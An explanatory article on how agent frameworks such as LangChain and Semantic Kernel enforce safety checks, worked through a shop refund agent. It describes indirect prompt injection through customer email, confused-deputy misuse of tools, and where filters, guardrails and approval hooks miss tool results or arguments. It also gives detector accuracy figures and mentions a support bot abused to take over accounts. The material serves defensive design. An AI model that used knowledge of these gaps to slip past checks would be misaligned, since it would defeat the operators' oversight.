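# Agent frameworks such as LangChain and Semantic Kernel as the place where LLM safety controls are enforced

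## How an agent framework connects a model to its tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a mailbox, query a database or pay anyone. An agent framework is a software library that connects the model to programs that can. The framework gives the model a list of functions, checks each model output for a request to use one, runs the requested function and adds the result to the model's next input. LangChain, LangGraph, Semantic Kernel and Microsoft Agent Framework are examples.

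A model running in such a loop is an agent. Programmers used that word loosely for years. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, by the developer and blogger Willison (2025), defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". LangChain's definition is "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness covers the prompt, the tools and any extra code the developer attaches to the loop, and most of it comes from the framework.

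### One run of a shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customer mail. Its developer has written four functions. `read_mail` returns the next unread message, `look_up_order` returns the details of an order, `send_reply` sends an email, and `issue_refund` refunds a customer's card. The developer has also written a system prompt, which comes before everything else the model reads and contains standing instructions to be polite and to refund goods that arrive broken. When new mail arrives, the shop's server starts a run with a short request to deal with it.

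The framework first describes the four functions to the model by turning each one into a JSON schema, a structured listing of the function's name, its parameters and their types, with a description if the developer wrote one. According to Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion*, Semantic Kernel does this only for functions that the developer has marked, so the model doesn't see helper functions. The model receives a function's schema and, later, its result, but never its code. OpenAI's *Function calling* states that the descriptions go into the system message, in a syntax that the model learned in training. The model therefore receives the list of tools as text in the prompt, which matters for security.

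The framework now sends the system prompt, the tool list and the conversation so far to the model. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which consists of an identifier, a function name and a set of arguments. In the shop's case, the first output is a call to `read_mail`. No mail has been read yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own".

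The rest of the round is conventional programming. The framework extracts the function name, converts the arguments from a string into the types that the function expects, and runs the function. It then appends the result to the conversation as a message with the role "tool" and sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model. Say the mail comes from a customer whose lamp, order 4172, arrived with a cracked base. The full run might go like this:

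| Round | What the model produces | What ordinary code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to `read_mail` | Fetches the message and adds its text to the prompt |
| 2 | A call to `look_up_order` with the number 4172 | Queries the order database and adds the buyer, price and delivery date |
| 3 | A call to `issue_refund` with the order number and an amount | Instructs the card processor to pay and adds a confirmation |
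| 4 | A call to `send_reply` with an address and a message | Sends the email and adds a confirmation |
| 5 | A short summary, with no tool call | Ends the loop and hands the summary to the shop's server |

All the actions involving money or mail are in the right-hand column, but the middle column contains the judgment that a cracked base deserves a refund and the choice of which order to refund and how much.

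A run normally ends when the model responds without calling a tool. An agent built with LangChain's *create_agent* function alternates between the model and the tools until that happens. Semantic Kernel stops at the same point or after a maximum number of iterations. LangChain also has a limit, but it is 9,999 steps by default, and LangChain advises developers to lower it for agents in production. A shop agent stuck in a loop could send thousands of replies before reaching that limit.

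If a function fails, the framework can return an error message to the model, which may then try again with different arguments. Many models can also produce several tool calls in one response, and OpenAI recommends that developers write code that assumes there will be several. If the shop's model calls the refund and reply tools together, the customer may read that the money is on its way when the payment has failed.

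Developers choose which function parameters the model fills in. In an example about refunds, OpenAI advises that if the application already has the order number, the developer should leave it out of the function's parameters and have the code supply it. Microsoft does the same in its example of a pizza-ordering assistant, where the model never handles the customer's cart number or payment number. Both companies present this mainly as a way to make the model's job easier and cheaper, but it also has a security benefit. If the shop's code correctly identifies which order an email belongs to, no text in the email can make the model refund a different order, because the function has no parameter for the order number.

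The developer's side normally runs the tools, but some model providers run certain tools on their own servers. Anthropic does this for web search, web page retrieval, code execution and searching through a large set of tools, and the loop for those tools runs inside its infrastructure. The shop's code usually receives a record of a search after the search has happened, so a check that the developer wrapped around the shop's own functions would come too late to stop it.

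A competent programmer could write this loop without a framework. Microsoft lists the steps as building the schemas, sending the history, parsing the response, invoking the function and returning the result, and calls the process "relatively complex". The work is more tedious than difficult, and people use a framework to avoid it. Every call to a developer's own tools then goes through the framework's code, which makes that code the obvious place to put a content filter, a permission check or a request for human approval. The frameworks provide attachment points for all of these.

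### What can go wrong, in security terms

In round 1, a stranger's text went into the prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. The glossary entry *prompt injection* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a higher-trust party. Here, the untrusted input is the mail and the higher-trust party is the shop's developer.

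NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in. The shop would face this if it offered the agent through a chat window on its website. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page or document. A customer attempts the indirect kind by sending the shop an email with passages aimed at the model, hoping to get a refund for an order they never placed.

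SQL injection is a similar problem, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a careless application executes them. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there may never be such a fix for language models, because a model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model marks the system prompt as instructions and the mail as data. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the mail, but it does not rule this out. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the shop, that means assuming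 a stranger can look up any order and pay out any refund that the functions allow.

How bad that is depends on what happens at the trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* uses the term for the lines between parts of a system that have different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls across such a line often need authentication and authorization, and data that crosses it may need validation. The shop agent has one trust boundary where mail enters the prompt and another, easier to miss, where the model's output reaches `issue_refund`. A tool call looks like an internal request because it is well-formed data from a component the shop chose, but a stranger's mail may have shaped every argument in it. In its security guidance for Agent Framework, Microsoft tells developers to treat arguments from the model as untrusted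 input, much like user input to a web application.

A sandbox limits the damage when something harmful gets through. NIST's *Sandbox* describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from system resources it isn't authorized to use. If the shop let its agent write and run small programs, say to add up a month's refunds, a sandbox could keep those programs away from the customer database and the payment keys.

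Without one, the shop would be exposed to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's machine. This can happen even when the developer never meant the agent to run code. If `look_up_order` passed the model's argument to a code interpreter instead of treating it as a plain number, code in a customer's email could run on the shop's server, and the attacker would no longer need the agent's tools.

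When someone finds a flaw of this sort in published software, it normally gets a CVE number, which is a public identifier, and usually a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The Hacker News, for example, lists CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain with a score of 9.3, along with the versions that fix it. If the shop had built its agent on LangChain, its staff could compare those versions with their own. The score would not measure the shop's own exposure, which depends on whether its agent uses the faulty code and on what the server can reach.

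### Where the frameworks came from

LangChain and LangGraph are open-source projects from the same company. LangChain is the general library for building applications on language models. LangGraph is for more complicated workflows, which a developer defines as a graph of steps that can branch and loop back. The two now overlap a good deal, because an agent made with LangChain's `create_agent` is a LangGraph graph with one node that calls the model and another that runs the tools.

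Microsoft had two agent frameworks for some time. Semantic Kernel was the stable one, with connectors to business systems, content moderation and monitoring. AutoGen came out of Microsoft Research and was for experimenting with several agents working together. On 1 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of a single successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, saying developers wanted AutoGen's ideas and Semantic Kernel's stability in one package. A release candidate followed in February 2026, and Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 for .NET and Python on 3 April 2026.

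Microsoft said in the preview announcement that the new framework did not replace the old ones. But it told VentureBeat that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel would stay in maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features, and that customers should plan to migrate. Companies rarely rewrite working software quickly, so Semantic Kernel's design and its flaws will probably matter for years.

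The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, had counted more than 52 million downloads of LangChain in a single week, along with 23 million of its core package and 9 million of LangGraph. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The core package's lower count is also a little odd, since LangChain depends on it. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough. Direct downloads also don't capture LangChain's full reach, because hundreds of other libraries wrap it or depend on it and so inherit its flaws, as the security firm Cyera pointed out in the same article.

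Much of the security advice for agents already relies on this kind of code. David C wants designers to put more weight on safeguards that do not involve a language model, and LangChain tells developers that some policies need enforcement "regardless of what the model does". A stronger claim is that an agent's safety depends on this code more than on the model. Supporters point out that the model only produces text, so if the code blocks a refund, the refund is not paid, even if the model was tricked into requesting it. Doubters reply that the code has had serious flaws of its own, and that the model's output still determines who gets the money within the limits the code sets.

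## Where filters and other checks attach to the agent loop

Code can block a refund only if the refund request passes through it. Agent frameworks therefore provide hooks, fixed points in the loop where the framework runs the developer's functions. A check's usefulness depends largely on which hook it is attached to and which part of the data it reads. The shop agent's run for the cracked lamp, with five model calls and four tool calls, shows the differences.

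### LangChain's six hooks

LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six hooks. Middleware is the code a developer attaches to them.

The `before_agent` hook runs once, at the start of each run. It receives the agent's state, which contains the message list and any extra fields the developer has defined. For the shop, that list holds only the server's short request to deal with new mail. The hook can return updates to the state. It can also return an instruction to jump to the end, which stops the run before the model has produced anything.

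`before_model` can do the same things but runs before every model call, which means five times in the lamp example. From the second call on, the message list includes the customer's mail, because `read_mail` has returned by then. `after_model` runs after each model response, before any tool it calls has run. In round 3, the shop's code could use this hook to compare the requested refund with the lamp's price and jump to the end if the amount was too high. `after_agent` runs once, after the final response, and can still rewrite that response, but by then the card processor has paid the refund and the customer has received the email.

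The last two hooks, `wrap_model_call` and `wrap_tool_call`, each receive a pending request and a function that carries it out, which LangChain calls the handler. The developer's code can call the handler once, several times to retry after an error, or not at all. In `wrap_model_call`, the code can switch to another model, edit the system prompt or shorten the list of tools. In `wrap_tool_call`, it can read the tool's name and arguments and, once the tool has run, the result.

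If the code never calls the handler, the tool doesn't run, but the agent may continue. The code can return another message in place of the tool's result, and the model proceeds from there. If a shop blocks a refund this way, the model is likely to try again with a smaller amount or write to the customer about a problem with the payment.

When a developer attaches several pieces of middleware, the "before" hooks run in the order of the list and the "after" hooks run in reverse. Suppose the shop has a logger and a filter that removes card numbers. If the filter comes first in the list, it cleans incoming text before the logger stores it, but cleans the model's responses only after the logger has stored them. If the logger comes first, it stores incoming text before the filter cleans it and responses afterward. The shop therefore needs two copies of the filter, one on each side of the logger.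 Following LangChain's general advice to put critical middleware first would protect only the incoming text in this log.

### Semantic Kernel's three filters

Semantic Kernel calls its middleware filters. Microsoft's *Using Filters in Semantic Kernel* (2024) describes their redesign in April 2024, and Microsoft released them for general use that November. Every filter receives a context object with the relevant data and a function named `next`, which runs the following filter or the operation itself, so the operation doesn't run if a filter doesn't call `next`.

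Microsoft's *What are Filters?* describes three types of filter. The function invocation filter runs each time Semantic Kernel invokes a function, whether the model or the developer's code requested it. The filter receives the function and its arguments. It can replace the result, handle an error, retry the function, or prevent the function from running by not calling `next`.

The prompt render filter runs when Semantic Kernel turns a prompt template into finished text. It can read and edit that text, or supply its own result so that the text never goes to the model. It doesn't run for functions written as ordinary code, such as `read_mail`, so it doesn't cover everything the model reads, although its name could mislead a developer into thinking it does. To inspect the mail, the shop would need a function invocation filter that looks at the result after calling `next`.

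The automatic function invocation filter runs only when the framework is handling the model's tool calls. It can access more context than the other two filters: the chat history, the list of all functions the model has just requested, and counts of model requests and function calls so far. The filter can cancel a single function by skipping `next`, in which case the loop moves on to the following function, or it can end the function-calling process by setting `Terminate`. If the shop's model requests a refund and a reply together and the filter only skips the refund, the loop still sends the reply promising the money.

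Semantic Kernel's filters can also fail to run. They belong to an object called the Kernel, and a developer who calls the chat service directly has to pass that object along. Otherwise, the model answers without any filter running. Microsoft also warns that the order of filters is not guaranteed if the developer registers them through dependency injection, a common way of assembling .NET programs, so the shop's logger and card filter could run in either order.

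### Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes three kinds of middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes input and output guardrails in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's agent framework, as well as tool guardrails that a developer attaches to individual tools.

| Check | When it runs | What it can read and change | How it stops things |
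|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework: agent middleware | Around the whole run | The messages going in and the final response | Skips the run and can return its own reply |
| Agent Framework: function middleware | Around each tool call | The function, its arguments and its result | Skips the call or ends the tool loop |
| Agent Framework: chat middleware | Around each model call, including those that carry tool results | The messages and settings sent to the model, and its response | Skips the model call |
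| Agents SDK: input guardrail | Once, at the start, on the first agent in a chain | Reads the user's input | Raises an error that halts the run |
| Agents SDK: output guardrail | Once, at the end, on the last agent in a chain | Reads the final output | Raises an error that halts the run |
| Agents SDK: tool guardrail | Before and after each call to the tool it is attached to | Reads the arguments and the result, and can replace the result | Rejects the call with a message or raises an error |

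OpenAI's input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, to save time. The agent may therefore call tools before a guardrail raises its error. A developer can change one setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail, which seems worthwhile for an agent that can pay out money.

OpenAI's tool guardrails cover only function tools, which developers define themselves. They do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. This gap matters because a shell can do far more damage than most functions a developer would write. A newer version of OpenAI's documentation adds that tool guardrails don't apply when one agent hands a conversation to another. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

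Microsoft warns that if .NET middleware ends Agent Framework's tool loop early, the chat history may contain a function call without a result, and later runs may be unable to use that history. If the shop blocked a bad refund this way, the customer's conversation might stop working.

Checks can also fail to run, for instance when the model behind one is unavailable, and the developer has to choose whether the agent then continues or stops. LangChain's general advice is not to let middleware errors crash the agent. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library treats a check that fails to run as passed by default. For cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The shop could reasonably block refunds when a check fails to run but still let replies through.

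### Why a check at the start misses the mail

LangChain suggests `before_agent` for authentication, rate limits and blocking inappropriate requests. These uses make sense because the requester's identity rarely changes during a run. But a check that runs only at the start misses prompt injection that arrives later. The shop's run begins with a request from its own server, which would pass any filter, and the stranger's text arrives one round later as the result of `read_mail`. OpenAI's input guardrails miss it for the same reason. Agent middleware in Microsoft's framework runs again at the end, but by then the agent has already acted on the mail.

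To catch the mail, a check has to run after the tool returns and before the next model call. It can attach at `wrap_tool_call` or `before_model` in LangChain, either of the two function filters in Semantic Kernel, the function or chat middleware in Agent Framework, or the output side of a tool guardrail in OpenAI's SDK.

A check at the end of the run has a similar weakness. The shop agent's final output is a short summary for the server, but the customer reads an email whose text is passed as an argument to `send_reply`. An output guardrail that checks for insults or leaked data would inspect the summary but not the email.

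A check attached to the right hook can still inspect the wrong message. One sample filter in LangChain's *Guardrails* looks for banned words only in the first message of the conversation. This works for a demonstration with a single question. But if the shop's chat window saved the history between runs, the first message would always be the customer's opening one, so the filter would miss any banned words the customer typed later.

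### Fixed rules and models as guardrails

LangChain distinguishes deterministic guardrails, which apply a fixed rule such as a word list or a pattern, from model-based guardrails, which use a classifier or another language model to evaluate the text.

Rules run quickly, take little compute, and give the same result every time. They work well for anything a programmer can define exactly, such as whether a refund exceeds the price of the order, but badly when the check depends on what a request means. LangChain's sample word filter refuses any request containing "hack", so it would block a customer's question about a hacksaw but allow a question about how to get into another person's account.

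*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences by giving models secrets to protect and trying to extract them. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result for checks in ordinary code, but protecting a known secret is a favourable case because the programmer can know exactly what must not appear. A rule such as "Do not refund people who are lying" is much harder to check in code because it doesn't specify what to block.

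A model-based guardrail can detect insults and prompt injections that a word list would miss, but it requires an extra model call and makes mistakes. LangChain's sample sends the agent's final answer to a smaller model, which is instructed to reply SAFE or UNSAFE. Because the text being checked is part of the smaller model's prompt, an attacker can try to influence that model too.

### LangChain's personal-data filter

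LangChain's built-in filter for personal data relies mostly on rules. By default, it detects five types: email addresses, credit card numbers, IP addresses, MAC addresses (which identify network hardware) and URLs. It also checks possible card numbers with the Luhn test, a checksum that every valid card number passes, so most long order numbers don't trigger the filter. Developers can add detectors for other types.

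There are four ways to handle a match. Redaction, the default, replaces the match with a label such as `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`. Masking hides most of it but leaves part visible, such as the last four digits of a card number. Hashing replaces it with a code that is the same each time for the same input, so the model can link two messages from one customer without receiving the email address. Blocking raises an error.

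By default, the filter checks user messages but not the model's output or tool results, unless the developer turns those options on. Suppose the shop attaches the email filter with its documented default settings and handles the lamp again. The filter checks the server's request and finds no address. `read_mail` returns the customer's message with an email address in it, and `look_up_order` returns the buyer's details. Both are tool results, so the filter does not check them, and the address goes to the model provider. If the model repeats the address in its closing summary, the filter does not remove it there either.

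Turning on the check for tool results hides email addresses from the model, but it also breaks the reply, because the model has only `[REDACTED_EMAIL]` and cannot fill in the recipient of `send_reply`. It is better for the shop's code to supply the recipient, just as it can supply the order number for a refund. The model doesn't need the address to write the reply, and it can't disclose addresses it never received, which limits what an injected instruction could obtain. A postal address would need a custom detector, since none of the five built-in types covers it.

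Many applications stream the model's answer piece by piece, so a filter that waits for the complete answer would run after the user has read it. A filter that checks each piece separately can miss an email address split across two pieces. When a developer turns on output checking, recent versions of LangChain therefore hold back the last 128 characters of each block of text until more text arrives or the block ends. They run the detector on the held text together with the new piece. They do the same for streamed tool arguments and tool results.

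This works if the match fits into 128 characters. The start of a longer match can go out before the rest arrives, so LangChain tells developers to keep custom matches within the limit. Email addresses and card numbers are nearly always short enough. A long access token may exceed the limit, as may a URL with tracking codes at the end, even though URLs are a built-in type.

### NeMo Guardrails on the same hooks

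Developers can use a toolkit instead of writing every check themselves. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, adds input and output checks, called rails, to applications built on language models. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains that in a LangChain agent, the input rails use the `before_model` hook and the output rails use `after_model`, so both run at every model call, including the intermediate ones that request tools.

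In NVIDIA's example, each rail prompts a language model with the message and a short company policy to decide whether to block the message. If an input rail blocks the message, the middleware skips the model call and jumps to the end of the run. If an output rail blocks the model's response, the middleware replaces it with a standard refusal. The refusal contains no tool call, so the loop ends as it would after any ordinary answer.

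The shop's run gets five input checks and five output checks, but the rails read only the `content` field of a message. NVIDIA warns that this leaves two gaps. The arguments of a tool call are in a different field, so no rail reads the refund amount or the text of the email to the customer. Tool results don't go through the input rails, so no rail reads the incoming mail. In the lamp example, the input rails check only the server's request, and rounds 2 to 5 give them nothing new to check.

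The output rails have little to check before the last round, because a response that requests a tool often has no ordinary text. Some of these rails wrongly flag the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn the output rails off, though it points out that this also removes the check on answers influenced by tool results. If the output rails stay on, they can still catch a bad final answer, but only after the refund went out in round 3. The middleware doesn't support streaming.

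NeMo Guardrails is still useful for a chatbot without tools, because the `content` field contains the whole conversation. A shop whose agent pays refunds would have to add its own check around the tools.

### How accurate the detectors are

Most model-based guardrails score text and treat it as an attack if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

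In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Liu used two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Each environment comes with the correct tool calls for its tasks. Liu ran those calls without a model to collect harmless results, then planted published attacks in the data and ran the calls again. A third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

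The detection rates below are measured at a threshold at which 1% of harmless text raises an alarm. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold instead.

| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
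| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard is the best on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training set and 55.8% of those carrying other attacks, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, led both agent tests.

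False alarms are a serious problem in an agent because a single one can interrupt a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. In one of Liu's examples, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Even a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms and at most one real one when screening 1,000 messages that include one attack.

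Detectors do better in tests on ordinary prompts. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 detectors and moderation models from 17 developers. On two public sets of injection prompts, PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms and took 0.21 seconds per prompt. A detector chosen on that result could still interrupt more than half of an agent's tasks, as happened on AgentDojo. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that three of the five larger models it tested caught 96 to 99% of 150 attacks from the Tensor Trust collection at a 1% false-alarm rate, and that the other two caught about 80%. The test had only 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means one or two false alarms. One guardrail in the same paper treated failed checks as passes by counting cut-off answers as harmless, and its detection rate fell to 55%.

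Moderation models screen for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making weapons, rather than for injections. Waibl and colleagues found that the best small ones are as accurate as large general models and much faster. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests, with no false alarms on 300 harmless ones, and took 0.19 seconds per request. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, with a 0.3% false alarm rate, and took 0.72 seconds. At 0.72 seconds each, ten sequential NeMo checks would add about seven seconds to the shop's run.

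Those test prompts were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which averages over several other benchmarks, reports much higher error rates. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones, while ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% and wrongly flagged 3.8%. General models missed fewer harmful items, 18.2% on average, but wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless ones. Borderline cases may explain part of the difference from the first test, though the models tested were also different.

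Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are even harder to detect. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0% of a set of jailbreaks collected from real use and OpenAI's moderation service detected 49.2%, with false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 2.2% on a separate harmless set. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks in tests by Waibl and colleagues, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Many of those prompts were innocent requests written like jailbreaks, and the detector mostly reacted to the form.

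A moderation model can't be expected to spot a bad refund, since a refund request contains nothing offensive. *StepGuard* (2026) found that such models generally do poorly on agent tests, and it presents a model that judges each tool call before it runs. On AgentDojo, 1.2% of attacks succeeded with this guard, and the agent still completed 90.7% of its legitimate tasks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the guard reduced the score for harmful actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

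All these detection rates come from tests on fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector generally get past it more often than those fixed attacks do.

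## Tool permissions and human approval

A permission check determines whether a particular tool call may go ahead, regardless of the text that led to it. It can therefore stop a bad refund even when a detector, which estimates whether text is an attack, flags nothing in the mail. "Permission" covers four separate controls, and a developer who has set up one can easily assume the others are in place.

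### Four controls on the refund tool

Tool exposure means choosing which functions' schemas to send to the model. The shop could leave out `issue_refund` until its code has matched the mail to a delivered order, because a model rarely requests a function that isn't in its prompt. Semantic Kernel groups functions into plugins. Unless the developer supplies a filter, it sends the model every function from the loaded plugins, according to *Comportamenti di scelta della funzione*, an Italian copy of Microsoft's documentation. A long list makes it more likely that someone has exposed a function by mistake, and one of Semantic Kernel's published flaws arose from such a mistake.

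Argument validation restricts the values a function accepts. Microsoft advises developers to compare arguments with known good values instead of filtering out bad ones, to enforce types and ranges, and to limit the length of text. For a refund, the schema can require the amount to be a number, but only the shop's database contains what the customer paid. The function therefore has to look up that price, subtract any earlier refund and reject any request for more than the remainder.

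The tool also needs a credential for the service it contacts. `issue_refund` uses the shop's key to the card processor, and that key can probably refund any payment the shop has taken. The model never receives the key, but the function uses it on the model's behalf. Agent Framework doesn't manage authentication for the services that tools contact, so the developer chooses the credential. The processor or cloud provider may offer one with narrower permissions.

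Approval means a person decides whether a tool call runs. A shop employee might see the order number, the amount and the customer's email, then accept or refuse the refund.

A request to refund $40 on order 4172 could pass the first three controls and still be wrong. The function is on the list, the amount matches the price and the key works, but someone other than the lamp's buyer may have written the email.

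### A tool with more rights than the person asking

Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. A program with broad rights acts for someone with narrower rights, but the system checks only the program's rights. Checking whether the agent may issue refunds is the wrong test for the shop, because the agent always may. The same gap in `look_up_order` could let any stranger who quotes the order number see the buyer's address.

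Customer service is especially exposed because one agent acts for many people with conflicting interests. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that no single user's intent should determine what such an agent may do, because a malicious user could then use it to do harm. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs about hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

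Before a refund, the check therefore has to confirm that this customer placed this order, that the order is still within the return period, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. The customer's identity has to come from code that authenticated the person, not from an argument that the model fills in. If the customer is using a chat window behind a login, the server already has the account number. Email is harder because senders can forge addresses, so the shop might send a confirmation link to the address stored with the order.

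OpenAI lists the calling identity among the things to check before a sensitive tool call, though only in its advice on cybersecurity work. The frameworks provide a hook for this check, but they have no record of who owns which order.

Asking the model to refuse improper requests is a weak substitute for tool permissions and human approval, and even when it refuses, the reason may have nothing to do with authorization. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorization decisions by agents, classified the reasons models gave for refusing. In its confused-deputy tests, 107 of 141 refusals cited authorization, 15 gave an unrelated reason and 19 were ambiguous. A model that refuses for an unrelated reason may well comply if the request is reworded.

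### How a run waits for a person

Human approval is awkward to program because people respond slowly. A clerk may answer a model's refund request an hour later, and the server may have restarted by then.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes middleware for human review of tool calls. The developer lists the tools that need review and the decisions a reviewer may make for each. When the model requests a listed tool, the middleware interrupts the run, and a component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state under a thread ID. The application shows the request to a reviewer, then resumes the run with the reviewer's decision and the same thread ID.

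A reviewer can make one of four decisions about a tool call. "Approve" runs the call unchanged, "edit" changes it before it runs, and "reject" sends the model a refusal with feedback. "Respond" is meant for tools that ask a person a question, and it gives the model the reviewer's text as a successful tool result. Using "respond" to deny a refund could therefore lead the model to tell the customer that the money is on its way.

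By default, the middleware runs at the `after_model` hook and collects all calls that need review into one interruption. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode that pauses each call separately as it starts. In either mode, the developer can add a function that checks a call's arguments to determine whether it needs review, for example only if a refund exceeds $50.

That function runs again when the agent resumes, and it must return the same result as before. If the result is now that no review is needed, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop requires approval once the day's refunds have passed $500. A refund pauses late in the evening, and a clerk rejects it the next morning. By then the daily total is back to zero, so the refund goes out anyway. LangChain documents this behaviour, but a developer could easily miss the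 bug in testing.

The newer mode can also run tools twice. If the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again reruns the tools, so the shop could issue two refunds. LangChain advises checking the answers first or sending them one at a time.

In Semantic Kernel, developers implement approval by writing a function invocation filter. The example filter in Microsoft's *Task automation with agents* checks whether the pending function is the one that creates orders. If it is, the filter prints a yes-or-no question and waits for an answer. If the answer is no, the filter skips the function and returns a message saying that the user did not approve it. Microsoft warns that without this message, the model would treat the skipped call as a technical fault and try again.

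The example waits for input at the console and saves nothing, so a web shop would have to build the saving and resuming itself. It also shows none of the order's details. A more basic problem is that it asks the user for approval. This makes sense for a personal assistant, but the shop agent's user is the customer, who would approve their own refund, so staff have to make the decision instead.

Agent Framework lets developers mark individual functions as needing approval. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that the run then ends with an approval request instead of a final answer. The application shows the function name and arguments, then passes the decision back in a new run. OpenAI's Agents SDK uses a similar flag on each tool, but returns a saved state from which the same run can continue.

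Sample code from both companies approves pending requests automatically to keep the examples short. Microsoft marks the line that developers should replace with real user input. If developers copy the code without replacing the automatic approval, it will approve every request.

### What runs when the developer adds nothing

The three frameworks discussed most here all default to automatic invocation, which means that the framework runs whatever call the model requests unless the developer has added a check. Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes* states this for Semantic Kernel, where a developer must switch on manual mode to see the requested functions and decide which to run. Microsoft's guidance for Agent Framework states that all tools run without user approval by default. In LangChain, a call waits for approval only if the developer has attached the middleware and listed the tool, so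 a tool that the developer forgot to list runs immediately.

Anthropic chose the opposite default for its Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in manual mode by default and deny tool calls that need approval unless something such as a rule or hook allows them. Microsoft has also moved a little in this direction. According to Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026), its agent harness, a ready-made set of components for Agent Framework, requires approval before every use of its file tools, even to read a file.

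There is a reasonable argument for invoking tools automatically, since most are harmless lookups and a framework can't tell from a function's name and parameters whether it moves money. But a developer's oversight is easier to catch if the framework denies calls by default. The shop's agent then can't pay refunds at all, which the first test would reveal. If the framework invokes tools automatically, the agent pays refunds without asking, and nobody may notice until the accounts are wrong.

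### What people do with approval requests

Microsoft suggests requiring approval for tools that have side effects, handle sensitive data, make irreversible changes or affect many things at once. Taken literally, this covers all four of the shop's tools, since even `read_mail` returns personal data. A shop that receives 200 messages a day like the lamp complaint would generate 800 approval requests a day.

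Most of what researchers know about how people handle approval requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because most of the commands are presumably safe. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve all kinds of request as readily.

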